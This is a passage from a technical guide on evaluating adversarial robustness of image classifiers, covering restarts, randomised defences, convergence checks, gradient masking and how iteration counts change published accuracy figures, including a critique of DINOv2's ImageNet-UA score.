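Restarts help when the result depends on where the search begins. As with random draws of rotations, ten restarts will succeed on most images where a single run succeeds fairly often, but on few where it succeeds 1% of the time. For these harder images, a better search method would help more than another ten restarts.

Mądry and colleagues varied both restarts and iterations on their adversarially trained MNIST network, at an L∞ radius of 0.3:

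| Iterations per run | 1 run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Twenty runs of 40 iterations lowered accuracy further than one run of 100, but they also used eight times as many iterations. The table has no single run of 800 iterations, so it can't be used to determine whether restarts or a longer run make better use of a fixed budget. In some cases, changing the attack method helped with less computation. When Croce and Hein tested the group's MNIST model, Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 88.6% with 5,000 forward passes and no gradients.

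Targeting a different wrong class in each run can also work better than drawing a new random start. Croce and Hein compared five random restarts of Auto-PGD, using the ordinary DLR loss, with nine targeted runs, one for each of nine wrong classes. The targeted runs gave lower accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in one case 35.9% instead of 48.4%. Some of the gap may be because the targeted runs used 900 iterations per image and the random restarts used 500. On MNIST, the random restarts usually did better.

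Restarts may still lower accuracy even when results vary little between random seeds. Kaufmann and colleagues ran their benchmark with five seeds and found that UA2 had a standard deviation of 0.1 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.04 for one trained against L2 attacks. The average is therefore stable, but different images may survive each run. Two runs that each leave 20% accuracy would together leave 20% if the same images survive both, but only 4% if survival is independent. To find out, the evaluator has to combine the results image by image. The ordinary ResNet-50 is also a poor test case because its UA2 is already only 1.6%, so restarts can't lower it much.

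Restarts can also redraw random elements that gradients can't adjust, such as the shapes of Kaleidoscope's polygons. Whether to keep the worst result depends on the threat model. An attacker who edits the image can choose the most damaging polygons, so the evaluator should keep the worst result. If the random element represents weather that nobody controls, averaging over the draws is more appropriate.

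Different values of δ can produce nearly the same image, since two random warp fields can look almost identical after blurring. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) addresses a related problem in Lp attacks by choosing starting points that spread out the model's outputs rather than only its inputs. The same idea could make restarts more useful for warps and weather effects, but the evaluator would have to apply it to δ.

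Other attacks begin outside the permitted set. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) starts from a distant image that the model already misclassifies. It uses up to ten bisection steps to find the decision boundary on the line between that image and the original, then follows the boundary towards the original. *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (2021), which attacks classifiers of three-dimensional shapes, starts with a larger radius and gradually shrinks it to the intended one. The larger set helps the search get past poor local maxima. The travel check for a central or random start doesn't apply to either method, because both start farther out and move inwards.

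### Keeping the best result

An attack should check the model's prediction at every iteration and record a success as soon as it finds a permitted image that causes an error. Saving only the point with the highest loss, as Auto-PGD does internally, can miss a success when the loss is cross-entropy, because an image the model classifies correctly can have a higher loss than one it misclassifies.

Some attacks, such as penalty methods and those that shrink their radius from 2ε to ε, can leave the permitted set during the search. Errors they find outside it, for example at 1.5ε, don't count. The evaluator should save the best image within the set separately from the point from which the search continues.

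### Models with random components

Some defences add noise or random transformations each time the model runs, so the same image can get different answers and different gradients. A single gradient may point the wrong way. Suppose the true derivative for one pixel value is 0.5 and the noise in each estimate of it has a standard deviation of 1. A single estimate has the correct sign about 69% of the time, and averaging 20 estimates raises this to about 99%.

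Croce and Hein therefore averaged 20 gradients at each iteration when they attacked randomised models, so 100 iterations take about as much computation as 2,000 on an ordinary model. They also changed Square Attack to accept a move only if it improved the average loss over 20 forward passes, and reduced it to 1,000 iterations to save time. They left out FAB because it produces images very close to the decision boundary, where a little randomness can restore the correct answer. In seven of nine tests, the resulting accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure. One defence's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

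Recording a success at the first error doesn't work for randomised models. If a model gets an image wrong 5% of the time by chance, an attack that checks it once at each of 100 iterations will record at least one error 99% of the time. The evaluator should choose the final image by its average loss, then measure accuracy with fresh random draws. Croce and Hein report the average over five such runs. *RobustBench* avoids the problem by leaving randomised models off its leaderboard.

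## Checking whether the attack has converged

An attack has converged when more iterations no longer make it noticeably stronger. Convergence doesn't guarantee that the search has found the worst permitted change, because a search can also stop improving when it gets stuck. The checks below start with those that need the least compute and move on to ones that can reveal a stuck search.

Evaluators can detect some problems before running the attack. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, first compute the gradient on a small random set of inputs. If the gradient is exactly zero or can't be computed correctly, the attack has no direction to follow. They then compare the loss at each input with the loss at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001. If the average difference is 10% or more, single gradients are probably too erratic to trust. For a warp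 or snow attack, the evaluator should make both measurements on the attack parameters δ, so that they also test the transformation. Pintor and colleagues note that their indicators extend to attacks of this form, and tested the indicators on audio and malware classifiers as well as image classifiers.

### Plotting loss and accuracy against iterations

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting an attack's success against the number of iterations, on at least a few inputs. The curve should eventually level off. One run is enough to draw it if the evaluator records, for each input, the first iteration tᵢ at which the model gives a wrong answer. Accuracy after t iterations is then

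Acc(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[tᵢ > t]

where tᵢ is 0 for an input that the model gets wrong before the attack and infinite for one that survives it. If 8 of 200 images first fail in the last ten iterations of a 100-iteration run, accuracy was still falling by 4 points per ten iterations, and the run was too short.

The loss on a single input should mostly rise from one iteration to the next. If it jumps up and down, a smaller step may help. To judge whether the loss has levelled off, Pintor and colleagues keep the best loss found so far, written B(t) after t iterations, and compute

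D = |B(n) − B(n − 10)| / (max B − min B)

for a run of n iterations. They treat the attack as unfinished on that input if D is at least 1%. Suppose the best loss rises from 0.5 to 4.5 over 100 iterations and was 4.4 at iteration 90. D is then 0.1/4.0, or 2.5%, so the attack needs more iterations or larger steps. But D is a relative measure. If the loss creeps from 0.500 to 0.501 in five iterations and then stays there, D is zero, although the attack has achieved almost nothing.

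The number of iterations needed is roughly proportional to the radius and inversely proportional to the step size. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at an L∞ radius of 8/255 usually converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations when each step is 1/255. They also cite a case that took a million iterations. Two of the flawed evaluations that Pintor and colleagues discuss used only 7 and 10 PGD steps.

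A curve averaged over many models can hide an attack's failure to converge on one of them. Kaufmann and colleagues plot accuracy against the amount of optimisation for the core ImageNet-UA attacks, averaged over all the models they benchmarked. Accuracy falls as the attacks run longer, which shows that the optimisation works in general, but the plot can't show whether the attacks converged on any particular model.

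The shape of the loss curve is also a weak indicator of robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of 20-iteration PGD runs on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. The average loss curves looked alike for adversarially trained models whose robust accuracies differed substantially. The distribution of iterations at which examples were first misclassified separated the models much better. Plotting accuracy as well as loss is therefore worthwhile, even though the attack optimises only the loss.

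Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, also recommend plotting accuracy against iterations, but partly to compare how quickly defences fail. They call a defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 iterations more resistant than one whose accuracy does so after 10. This difference matters if the attacker has a limited number of queries. If the attacker has full access to the model, both defences have a robust accuracy of zero, and only the level at which the curve flattens matters.

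### Doubling the number of iterations

Once a curve looks flat, Carlini and colleagues suggest running the attack for twice as many iterations and checking that it doesn't succeed more often. If all other settings stay the same, the longer run repeats the shorter one before continuing, so the evaluator only has to count the inputs that fail in the additional iterations. If none of 200 inputs that survived the shorter run fails, the evaluator can be 95% confident that less than 1.5% of such inputs would fail in a larger sample.

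Auto-PGD shortens its steps towards the end of every run, so its loss curve flattens whether or not it has found a strong attack. The evaluator should compare a complete 100-iteration run with a complete 200-iteration run instead of looking at the end of one curve.

The doubling test can miss slow progress. Suppose every doubling lowers accuracy by 0.4 points and the evaluator ignores changes smaller than 0.5 points. The attack would pass the test at 100 iterations, but ten more doublings, to 102,400 iterations, would lower accuracy by 4 points. Running one much longer attack on a small sample guards against this.

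The more serious problem is that a stuck attack easily passes a convergence check. *MemLoss* (2025) reports that raising PGD from 40 to 200 iterations lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 52.23% to 52.13%, and concludes that the model is free of gradient obfuscation (also called gradient masking). This shows that extra steps of this PGD attack don't help, but an attack with useless gradients would give the same result. The paper's use of AutoAttack is better evidence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) varies the iteration count from 1 to 200 and treats the falling accuracy as a sign that gradients aren't masked. This isn't conclusive either, since partial masking lets an attack succeed on some images and fail on others.

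Attack success can also plateau for one method while still rising for another. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tested an attack that combines a gradient method, CAPGD, with a search method, MOEVA, on models that classify rows of data. For standard models, extra CAPGD iterations had little effect. Extra MOEVA iterations mattered mainly on a dataset of web addresses and on tree-based models, which have no gradients for CAPGD to use. Foundation models, which are trained to handle many datasets, seemed more sensitive to the number of CAPGD iterations. An iteration count that passes the doubling test on one model may therefore be too low for another.

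### Why a plateau may be a poor local optimum

PGD stops making progress when it reaches a point where no small permitted step raises the loss, but the loss at that point can be far below the maximum over the permitted set.

Suppose an attack rotates an image by up to 30° in either direction and uses a margin loss that is positive when the model is wrong. The loss has a low peak of −1 at 5° and a high peak of +0.5 at 25°, with a valley between them at 12°. A run that starts at 8° climbs to 5° and stays there, whether it has 50 iterations or 5,000. Its loss curve flattens and the image counts as robust, even though a 25° rotation would fool the model. If only starts above 12° reach the high peak, a run from a random angle succeeds 30% of the time. Doubling the iterations doesn't change that rate, but at least one of ten random restarts succeeds 97% of the time.

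Flat regions and inaccurate projections, such as the approximate Wasserstein projection, can hold a search in place in the same way.

For L∞ attacks on small images, Mądry and colleagues found that the local maxima of the loss had similar values, so a plateau in the loss is a reasonably trustworthy sign of convergence on models like theirs. An evaluator can't assume the same for warps, colour changes or weather effects. The next checks therefore change something other than the iteration count.

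### Plotting accuracy against radius

True robust accuracy can't rise with the radius, so if measured accuracy does, the attack has missed adversarial examples at the larger radius. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the curve of accuracy against radius until the attack succeeds on every input. At an L∞ radius of 0.5, for example, an attack can turn any image with pixels in [0, 1] into the same solid grey, so no model can do better than guessing.

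Published checks often increase the attack radius and measure how far accuracy falls. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) raises the radius of AutoAttack from 4/255 to 32/255 on CIFAR-10 and finds that accuracy falls to almost zero. If accuracy levels off well above zero, this suggests that the attack is failing to find adversarial examples within the larger radius.

Pintor and colleagues use this idea to test for stuck searches by removing the radius. If the attack still can't fool the model, the search must have failed, because the permitted set now contains real images of every other class. They run the test on a small sample when an attack keeps failing and the other indicators show no problem.

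Some non-Lp attacks can leave accuracy well above zero even at full strength. The Blur attack in ImageNet-UA mixes each pixel with a blurred copy of the image, so at full strength it only blurs the image. A model that recognises blurred photographs may then keep a high accuracy even if the attack has converged. The Mix attack blends the image with a photograph from another class, so with no limit it can replace the original completely, and accuracy against the original label should fall close to zero. Before using near-zero accuracy as a test of convergence, the evaluator should work out what the transformation produces at full strength. If people can still recognise the result, accuracy need not reach zero.

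An attack can still be weak even if accuracy falls smoothly as the radius grows. In Wu and colleagues' tests, accuracy under the approximate Wasserstein attack fell steadily, but it was far higher at every radius than under exact projection. Plotting accuracy against radius reveals attacks that stop getting stronger at larger radii, but it can miss an attack that is too weak by a similar amount at every radius.

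### Changing the loss or the optimiser

When an attack gets stuck using one loss, switching to another can help it progress. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the weakness of earlier gradient attacks to images that the model still classifies correctly despite a high loss. Its attack first lowers the probability of the correct class, then switches to a loss based on the gap between the correct class and the wrong ones. The paper reports stronger results than earlier methods. Rounding errors in cross-entropy gradients are another reason to change the loss, because they can make a model look more robust than it is. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines these errors.

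Combining the results from different losses image by image is better than choosing the loss with the lower average accuracy. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) attacked an ImageNet-100 model at an L2 radius of 4.7. Auto-PGD left 42.4% accuracy with cross-entropy and 44.1% with a margin loss. Counting an image as robust only if it survived both gave 40.9%, because the margin loss succeeded on some images where cross-entropy failed. Adding a different optimiser lowered the figure to 40.5%.

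Two similar attacks can share a weakness. PGD depends on the same gradients with or without a random start and will often get stuck on the same images, so agreement between the two versions is weak evidence that the search has worked.

### Running an attack without gradients

An attack with access to gradients has more information than one that uses only the model's outputs, so it should do better. Carlini and colleagues treat a gradient-free attack doing better as strong evidence of gradient masking. They advise comparing results on individual inputs as well as averages, because there should be very few inputs on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds.

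Dong and colleagues report results for several CIFAR-10 defences at an L∞ radius of 8/255. BIM is essentially PGD without a random start. NES and NATTACK did not use the model's gradients and could query it up to 20,000 times per image.

| Defence | BIM | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 48.3% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| TRADES, another form of adversarial training | 56.8% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
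| ADP, a group of models trained to differ | 12.2% | 12.1% | 2.4% |
| RSE, which adds random noise inside the model | 23.5% | 79.7% | 48.6% |

NATTACK beat BIM by nearly 10 points against ADP, so BIM had missed many adversarial examples. Running NES alone would hardly have revealed this. Against TRADES, NATTACK and BIM differed by only one point. Against RSE, both gradient-free attacks, NATTACK and NES, did much worse than BIM, probably because randomness in the model's outputs hides the effect of each trial change to the input.

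Randomness can prevent gradient-free attacks from revealing that a model's gradients are useless. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes fully differentiable models that resisted PGD and the gradient attacks in AutoAttack. Gradient-free attacks could be effective against single models of this kind, which the paper takes to have masked gradients. Those attacks failed against randomized ensembles of the models, and a CIFAR-10 ensemble kept about 91% accuracy under AutoAttack. Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the random choices first and confirming that the attack then succeeds.

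The check is also less informative for attacks with many parameters. Random search hardly worked with the core ImageNet-UA attacks, so we can conclude little from its failure on a particular model. A transfer attack, which optimises an image against one model and tests it on another, is a useful alternative because it doesn't need the target's gradients. Kaufmann and colleagues tried this with the eight core attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50. The model's average accuracy was 56.4% with random attack parameters, 42% to 43% with images optimised against two ordinary models, and 37.0% with images optimised against an adversarially trained model. This is consistent with the advice of Carlini and colleagues to include a strong adversarially trained model among the source models.

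If every attack fails, the evaluator can test the attack on a problem with a known answer. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes building a copy of the defence, as similar as possible to the original, with an adversarial example planted within the radius. The evaluator then runs the original attack on the copy. If the attack finds no adversarial example, it is too weak to support a claim about the original. For a warp attack, the planted example would have to be a warp that the radius permits. Passing the test doesn't prove that the attack would find every natural adversarial example, which may be harder to reach than the planted one.

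### DINOv2 on ImageNet-UA

These checks conflict most clearly with the reported result for DINOv2, the Meta vision model that leads the 2023 ImageNet-UA results. Kaufmann and colleagues ran three levels of L∞ attack on two sizes of DINOv2 and on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They call the strongest level AutoAttack, but it includes only the untargeted and targeted Auto-PGD attacks from that suite.

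| Model | Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained | PGD | 46.8% | 38.9% | 23.9% |
| | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 46.2% | 37.9% | 22.6% |
| | Both Auto-PGD attacks | 43.6% | 33.8% | 18.4% |
| DINOv2 ViT-base | PGD | 12.0% | 11.4% | 11.0% |
| | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| | Both Auto-PGD attacks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | PGD | 16.7% | 15.3% | 14.4% |
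| | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| | Both Auto-PGD attacks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The radius check suggests a problem without requiring a new attack. Quadrupling the radius removed about half of the ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD, but only 14% of the large DINOv2's. The second optimiser confirms the problem. Together, the two Auto-PGD attacks fooled DINOv2 on essentially every image at 2/255, and those altered images are also permitted at 8/255. PGD therefore missed an adversarial example for essentially all of the 14.4% of images it counted as robust at 8/255.

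The iteration checks might not have caught this. An attack stuck on a plateau would have passed the doubling test, and PGD's 50 steps were long enough in total to cross the permitted set several times, so the problem wasn't that PGD couldn't move far enough. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy removed nearly all of the remaining accuracy on the full ImageNet, which suggests that the problem was how PGD searched. On the 100-class subset, however, the same Auto-PGD attack left the large model with 17.3% accuracy at 4/255, and only the targeted attack reduced it to zero, so the choice of loss evidently mattered too.

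Later work also found that DINOv2 isn't robust to this kind of attack. *Beyond Classification* (2025) found that ordinary PGD severely degraded the performance of a small DINOv2, although the model performed well under blur, greyscale conversion and JPEG compression. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) found DINOv2 extremely vulnerable even to attacks that disrupt its internal representation of an image without targeting a particular task.

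None of these results directly tests DINOv2's UA2 score of 27.7%. The score is doubtful because it comes from the same PGD method that failed on this model, applied to attack parameters instead of pixels. If PGD also failed on warps or snow, the model's reported accuracy under those attacks is too high. (A shorter table in the same paper gives 27.2% for UA2 and 27.7% for L∞ accuracy, but the appendix supports the main table's L∞ figure of 15.3%.)

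DINOv2's lead is also small enough for one attack to remove it. The next-highest UA2 in the main table is 25.8%, from a vision transformer trained against L∞ attacks. Summed over the eight core attacks, DINOv2's accuracies are only 15.3 points higher than that model's. DINOv2 has 14.3% accuracy under JPEG, whereas the other models in the table without adversarial training have 0.2% or less. The JPEG attack limits its parameters by an L∞ norm, as the pixel attack does, and the 14.3% is suspiciously close to DINOv2's 15.3% accuracy under PGD on pixels. If a better search reduced its JPEG accuracy to zero, DINOv2's UA2 would be 25.9%, almost the same as the L∞-trained model's.

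There are still reasons not to dismiss the score. Changing the attack changes the loss surface that PGD searches, so PGD may fail on pixels but work on warps. ConvNeXt-V2-huge, which plain PGD on pixels reduced to 0.0% accuracy, kept 42.5% under Elastic, close to DINOv2's 42.6%. A model can evidently have no L∞ robustness and still withstand many of the warps that PGD finds. A stronger search might also lower other models' scores and leave DINOv2 in first place.

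Running both Auto-PGD attacks on the parameters of all eight core attacks would largely settle the question. The test should include DINOv2, the L∞-trained transformer and ConvNeXt-V2-huge, use several restarts at all three radii, and count an image as robust only if every run fails. JPEG is the natural attack to start with. If DINOv2 fell below the transformer under the stronger search, weak attacks would explain its first place. If it stayed near 27.7%, the score would be much more credible, though still only an upper bound. The variation of 0.1 points or less between random seeds doesn't help here, because Kaufmann and colleagues measured it only on two ResNet-50s.

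### Stopping when the solution meets a test

PGD usually stops after a fixed number of iterations, whether or not it has converged. Liang and colleagues offer an alternative called PWCF (PyGRANSO with Constraint-Folding). PyGRANSO is a general solver for constrained optimisation that requires the loss and the distance to have gradients almost everywhere. It doesn't require a projection formula, so it can handle limits based on LPIPS and other unusual distances.

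The solver slows down as the number of constraints grows, and an ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values that must each stay between 0 and 1. Constraint folding combines them. If every constraint has the form cᵢ(x′) ≤ 0, the solver measures how far each one is violated and takes the Euclidean length of the list:

√( Σᵢ max(cᵢ(x′), 0)² ) ≤ 0

Suppose three constraints have values of −0.2, 0.03 and 0.04. The first is satisfied and contributes nothing, so the combined violation is √(0.03² + 0.04²), or 0.05. The combined violation is zero only when the image satisfies every constraint, so combining the constraints doesn't change which images are permitted.

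A run then proceeds as follows.

1. Start from several random points and run each for a few iterations, for example ten starts of 20 iterations.
2. Continue only from the start that gave the best permitted image, or the smallest violation if none was permitted.
3. At each iteration, use current and past gradients to choose a direction that balances a higher loss against a smaller violation.
4. Do a line search, which tries different step lengths in that direction and accepts one that makes enough progress.
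5. Stop when both the stationarity measure and the total constraint violation are below 0.01, or after a maximum of 400 iterations.

In this example, the first two steps address poor local optima with at most about 600 iterations, compared with 4,000 for ten full runs. They could still discard a start that improves slowly at first but would have ended highest.

Stationarity means that no small permitted move would improve the objective. Inside the permitted set, this requires a gradient near zero, but at the edge the gradient may be large if it points out of the set. If a run reaches 400 iterations without meeting both tolerances, that image needs more work. An evaluator using PGD can roughly measure stationarity by taking one more small gradient step, projecting, and recording how far the parameters moved.

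Liang and colleagues illustrate the problem with fixed iteration counts by recording the iteration at which Auto-PGD and FAB found their best points. They used 88 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 500 iterations and 85 ImageNet-100 images with a limit of 1,000. The results varied widely, and the attacks found many of their best points after AutoAttack's default of 100 iterations. They conclude that the default stops too early and that even their longer limits may not be enough.

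The spread is good evidence that images need different numbers of iterations, but the Auto-PGD histograms probably overstate the harm of stopping at 100. In a run planned for 100 iterations, Auto-PGD would have reduced its step size sooner, so it would have found its best points earlier. The loss can also keep rising long after the model misclassifies an image, but this doesn't change robust accuracy. A histogram of the iteration at which the attack first succeeds on each image would show the harm of stopping early more directly.

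Liang and colleagues also compared PWCF with the perceptual attacks on the ImageNet-100 validation set, using an LPIPS radius of 0.5 and a model trained to resist perceptual attacks. An attack counted as successful only if it fooled the model and stayed within that radius.

| Attack | Success, cross-entropy | Over the limit, cross-entropy | Success, margin loss | Over the limit, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
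| Perceptual PGD (PPGD) | 25.5% | 5.44% | 38.5% | 0.00% |
| Lagrangian attack (LPA) | 80.5% | 0.00% | 97.0% | 0.00% |
| Fast version of LPA | 3.54% | 73.8% | 56.8% | 41.6% |
| PWCF | 93.6% | 0.62% | 100% | 0.00% |

PWCF did best with either loss, but its lead over PPGD may be exaggerated. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests of their AlexNet-based model, PPGD caused errors on 68.9% of images and LPA on 98.4%. The gain over a well-run LPA is therefore probably 3 points or less at this radius. The test was also fairly easy. When Liang and colleagues searched for the smallest successful change on 85 images, every distance was well below 0.5, so a smaller radius would separate the attacks better.

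A principled stopping rule doesn't guarantee a strong attack. On a CIFAR-10 model with 90.8% clean accuracy, PWCF with cross-entropy left accuracy at 88.7% at an L∞ radius of 0.03, while Auto-PGD with the same loss lowered it to 69.4%. With a margin loss, PWCF lowered it to 68.2%. Liang and colleagues suspect that cross-entropy gradients grow so large that the solver has difficulty balancing them against the constraints. To limit this, they cap the loss at about 2.3 for ten classes. The earlier *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) used a cap of 10, and PWCF with cross-entropy left accuracy at 73.6% in the corresponding test. The cap may not explain the whole difference, but it is another setting an evaluator has to check.

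PWCF is about ten times slower than Auto-PGD with five restarts of 100 iterations, so it makes more sense as a second optimiser on a few hundred images than as the main attack. It could also search over the parameters of a warp or snow attack, since those transformations are differentiable. Its stationarity measure would show whether the search had reached a point that small steps can't improve, but that point could be a local maximum well below the global one.

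## How much the settings change measured robustness

A convergence check covers only one attack on one model. To judge how far published robustness figures depend on their settings, we need experiments that change one setting and hold the rest fixed. Most of these experiments vary the iteration count. Quadrupling it hardly changes the results in some, but in others tripling it removes two thirds of a model's remaining accuracy or changes which of two models looks better.

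### From 100 to 300 iterations on CIFAR-10

In 2019, Laidlaw and Feizi tested three attacks on CIFAR-10: their own recolouring attack, an L∞ attack at a radius of 8/255, and Xiao and colleagues' warping attack. They also combined the attacks by applying the changes one after another and optimising all the parameters together. They trained seven networks, one for each combination of the three attacks, and an eighth with TRADES, a form of adversarial training designed for added noise.

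The table gives each network's accuracy after 100 and after 300 iterations, in percent.

| Trained against | L∞ | Recolouring | Warp | Recolouring + L∞ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise (TRADES) | 53.8 → 53.6 | 64.8 → 59.2 | 30.9 → 26.6 | 29.0 → 22.0 | 8.1 → 5.7 |
| L∞ | 32.2 → 30.6 | 55.4 → 50.6 | 17.8 → 16.0 | 12.7 → 8.9 | 3.7 → 2.2 |
| Recolouring | 6.8 → 5.7 | 50.2 → 45.8 | 4.6 → 3.6 | 1.6 → 0.9 | 0.8 → 0.2 |
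| Warp | 0.8 → 0.5 | 12.0 → 8.0 | 30.5 → 26.2 | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.1 → 0.0 |
| Warp + L∞ | 36.5 → 35.4 | 47.7 → 42.7 | 26.3 → 21.9 | 17.4 → 12.2 | 6.7 → 4.1 |
| Recolouring + warp | 4.0 → 0.7 | 30.9 → 23.0 | 19.9 → 10.9 | 2.4 → 0.5 | 3.4 → 0.4 |
| Recolouring + L∞ | 21.4 → 7.5 | 25.4 → 19.5 | 4.1 → 2.7 | 14.9 → 5.2 | 7.9 → 4.6 |
| All three | 18.0 → 7.3 | 22.6 → 17.2 | 6.2 → 3.5 | 15.4 → 5.5 | 8.8 → 3.6 |

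The TRADES row suggests that L∞ attacks converge quickly and non-Lp attacks slowly. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points under the L∞ attack, 5.6 under recolouring, and 7.0 under recolouring plus L∞. The 0.2-point drop is no larger than the difference between the two sets of results in the model's accuracy on unaltered images.

The model trained against recolouring plus L∞ is an exception to the rule. Its accuracy under that combined attack fell from 14.9% to 5.2%, but its accuracy under the L∞ attack alone also fell, from 21.4% to 7.5%, the largest fall for any attack on any model in the study. The model trained against all three attacks shows the same pattern. On the other six models, the extra iterations lowered L∞ accuracy by 0.2 to 3.3 points and recolouring accuracy by 4.0 to 7.9 points. Recolouring therefore needed more than 100 iterations on every trained model, while the extra iterations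 made a large difference to the L∞ attack on only two.

Those two models may have learned to resist attacks of a particular length. Laidlaw and Feizi used 100 iterations in training, so the 100-iteration test matches the training setting. Partial gradient masking would produce this result, because it slows an attack without removing the adversarial examples. The models' accuracy on unaltered images is a further hint. It was 88.5% and 88.9%, compared with 84.8% for the model trained against L∞ alone. Real L∞ robustness usually reduces ordinary accuracy, and these two models seem to have lost little. Laidlaw and Feizi don't discuss this explanation, and running AutoAttack on the two models would be a good test of it.

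They suggest that the combined attacks may need more iterations because these have more parameters to optimise, but the results give this only limited support. Recolouring moves the points of a 16 × 32 × 32 grid of colours, so it has 49,152 parameters, whereas the L∞ attack on a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Adding the L∞ attack to recolouring therefore raises the total by only 6%. Yet on the TRADES model, the last 200 iterations removed about 9% of the remaining accuracy under recolouring and 24% under the combination. They removed 26% under warp plus L∞, which has only about 5,000 parameters. It may be harder to optimise two kinds of change together than to optimise many parameters of one kind.

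Results from a second version of the recolouring attack show that the effect of extra iterations depends on the model. The main version describes colours in CIELUV, a colour space in which equal distances look about equally different to people. The second uses red, green and blue values and has almost as many parameters. With the second version, extra iterations lowered the TRADES model's accuracy only from 81.6% to 81.3%, but they lowered the accuracy of the model trained against recolouring from 50.1% to 43.5%. The TRADES model scored 84.4% on unaltered images, so the attack had found few errors at either iteration count, and the small drop is probably not a sign of good convergence.

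The attacks may also have been weaker at 100 iterations because their parameters could not move far enough. Laidlaw and Feizi used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients, with a fixed learning rate of 0.001. Each parameter therefore moves by roughly 0.001 per iteration at most, or 0.1 in 100 iterations. That is 3.2 times the L∞ radius but only 1.7 times the CIELUV recolouring radius of 0.06. Some of the apparent difference between Lp and non-Lp attacks could come from using the same learning rate for both.

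Laidlaw and Feizi report no run longer than 300 iterations, so the 59.2% for TRADES under recolouring is an upper bound. The study does not show how far below it the true figure lies.

### From 50 to 200 iterations on ImageNet

In the 2019 ImageNet-UA study, by contrast, Kang and colleagues repeated their evaluation of adversarially trained models on the 100-class subset with 50 iterations instead of 200, and described the differences as minor. Their attacks included Elastic, Fog, Snow and Gabor, so non-Lp attacks don't always need hundreds of iterations.

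The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. The most important is probably the step size. Laidlaw and Feizi kept theirs fixed, so their 100-iteration attack was in effect a 300-iteration attack stopped early. Kang and colleagues used larger steps when there were fewer iterations. Suppose the best δ is 2ε from the starting point and every step points towards it. With a fixed step of 0.01ε, an attack needs 200 iterations to reach it and has covered only a quarter of the distance after 50. With Kang and colleagues' rule, a 50-iteration attack takes steps of 0.14ε and arrives after 15. They therefore measured how much strength an attack loses when its step size is adjusted for fewer iterations, which can be much less than it loses when a longer attack is stopped early.

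They also trained their models against much shorter attacks than the 50 and 200 iterations they tested with, using 30 iterations for Elastic and 10 for the rest. If a model learns to resist attacks of the length it trained on, its measured robustness would drop somewhere between 10 and 50 iterations, and a comparison of 50 with 200 would miss the drop.

The attacks were also targeted, each meant to make the model predict one wrong class chosen at random. For many images, there may be no permitted change that produces that class, even if one would produce a different wrong class. Extra iterations then make little difference, and accuracy stays high at both iteration counts. This would make the 50-iteration attack look adequate without showing that either attack is strong. The size of this effect is uncertain, because reaching a distant target class can also take more iterations, which would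 make the iteration count matter more.

Adversarial training tends to make a model's loss smoother and easier to search, which is another possible reason for the small differences. It can't explain the disagreement with Laidlaw and Feizi, because their models had adversarial training too. It also limits how far the result extends, since fifty iterations may be enough for these models but too few for a defence that masks its gradients.

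Finally, many of the results could not have changed much with the iteration count. At the smallest radii, models trained against an attack scored close to their accuracy on unaltered images, and at the largest JPEG radius the best of them scored only 1.1%. The middle radii are a better test of whether iterations matter, because many images there may withstand a short attack but not a longer one.

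### Tests from 2024 to 2026

Newer papers have varied the iteration count for several other non-Lp attacks. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that edit a photograph of a face, for example by changing its apparent age or pose, so that a recognition system no longer matches it to another picture of the same person. Its own attack, BoundStyle, adjusts the internal code from which an image generator produces the face, within an L2 radius. An older attack, DiffPrivate, uses a diffusion model. The table shows the share of 216 same-person pairs that one system still matched.

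| Iterations | BoundStyle | DiffPrivate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | – |
| 5 | 50.5% | – |
| 10 | 47.4% | 98.1% |
| 15 | 47.2% | – |
| 30 | 39.5% | – |
| 50 | 38.8% | 51.9% |
| 70 | – | 41.7% |
| 100 | – | 41.2% |
| 250 | – | 41.2% |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that both attacks level off, and they use 30 iterations for BoundStyle and 70 for DiffPrivate. The evidence is good for DiffPrivate, where going from 70 to 250 iterations changed the result for only one pair. It is weaker for BoundStyle, where accuracy barely changed between 10 and 15 iterations, then dropped by almost 8 points by 30. An evaluator who stopped at 15 because the curve looked flat would have stopped too early, and a run of 50 iterations is too short to rule out another drop.

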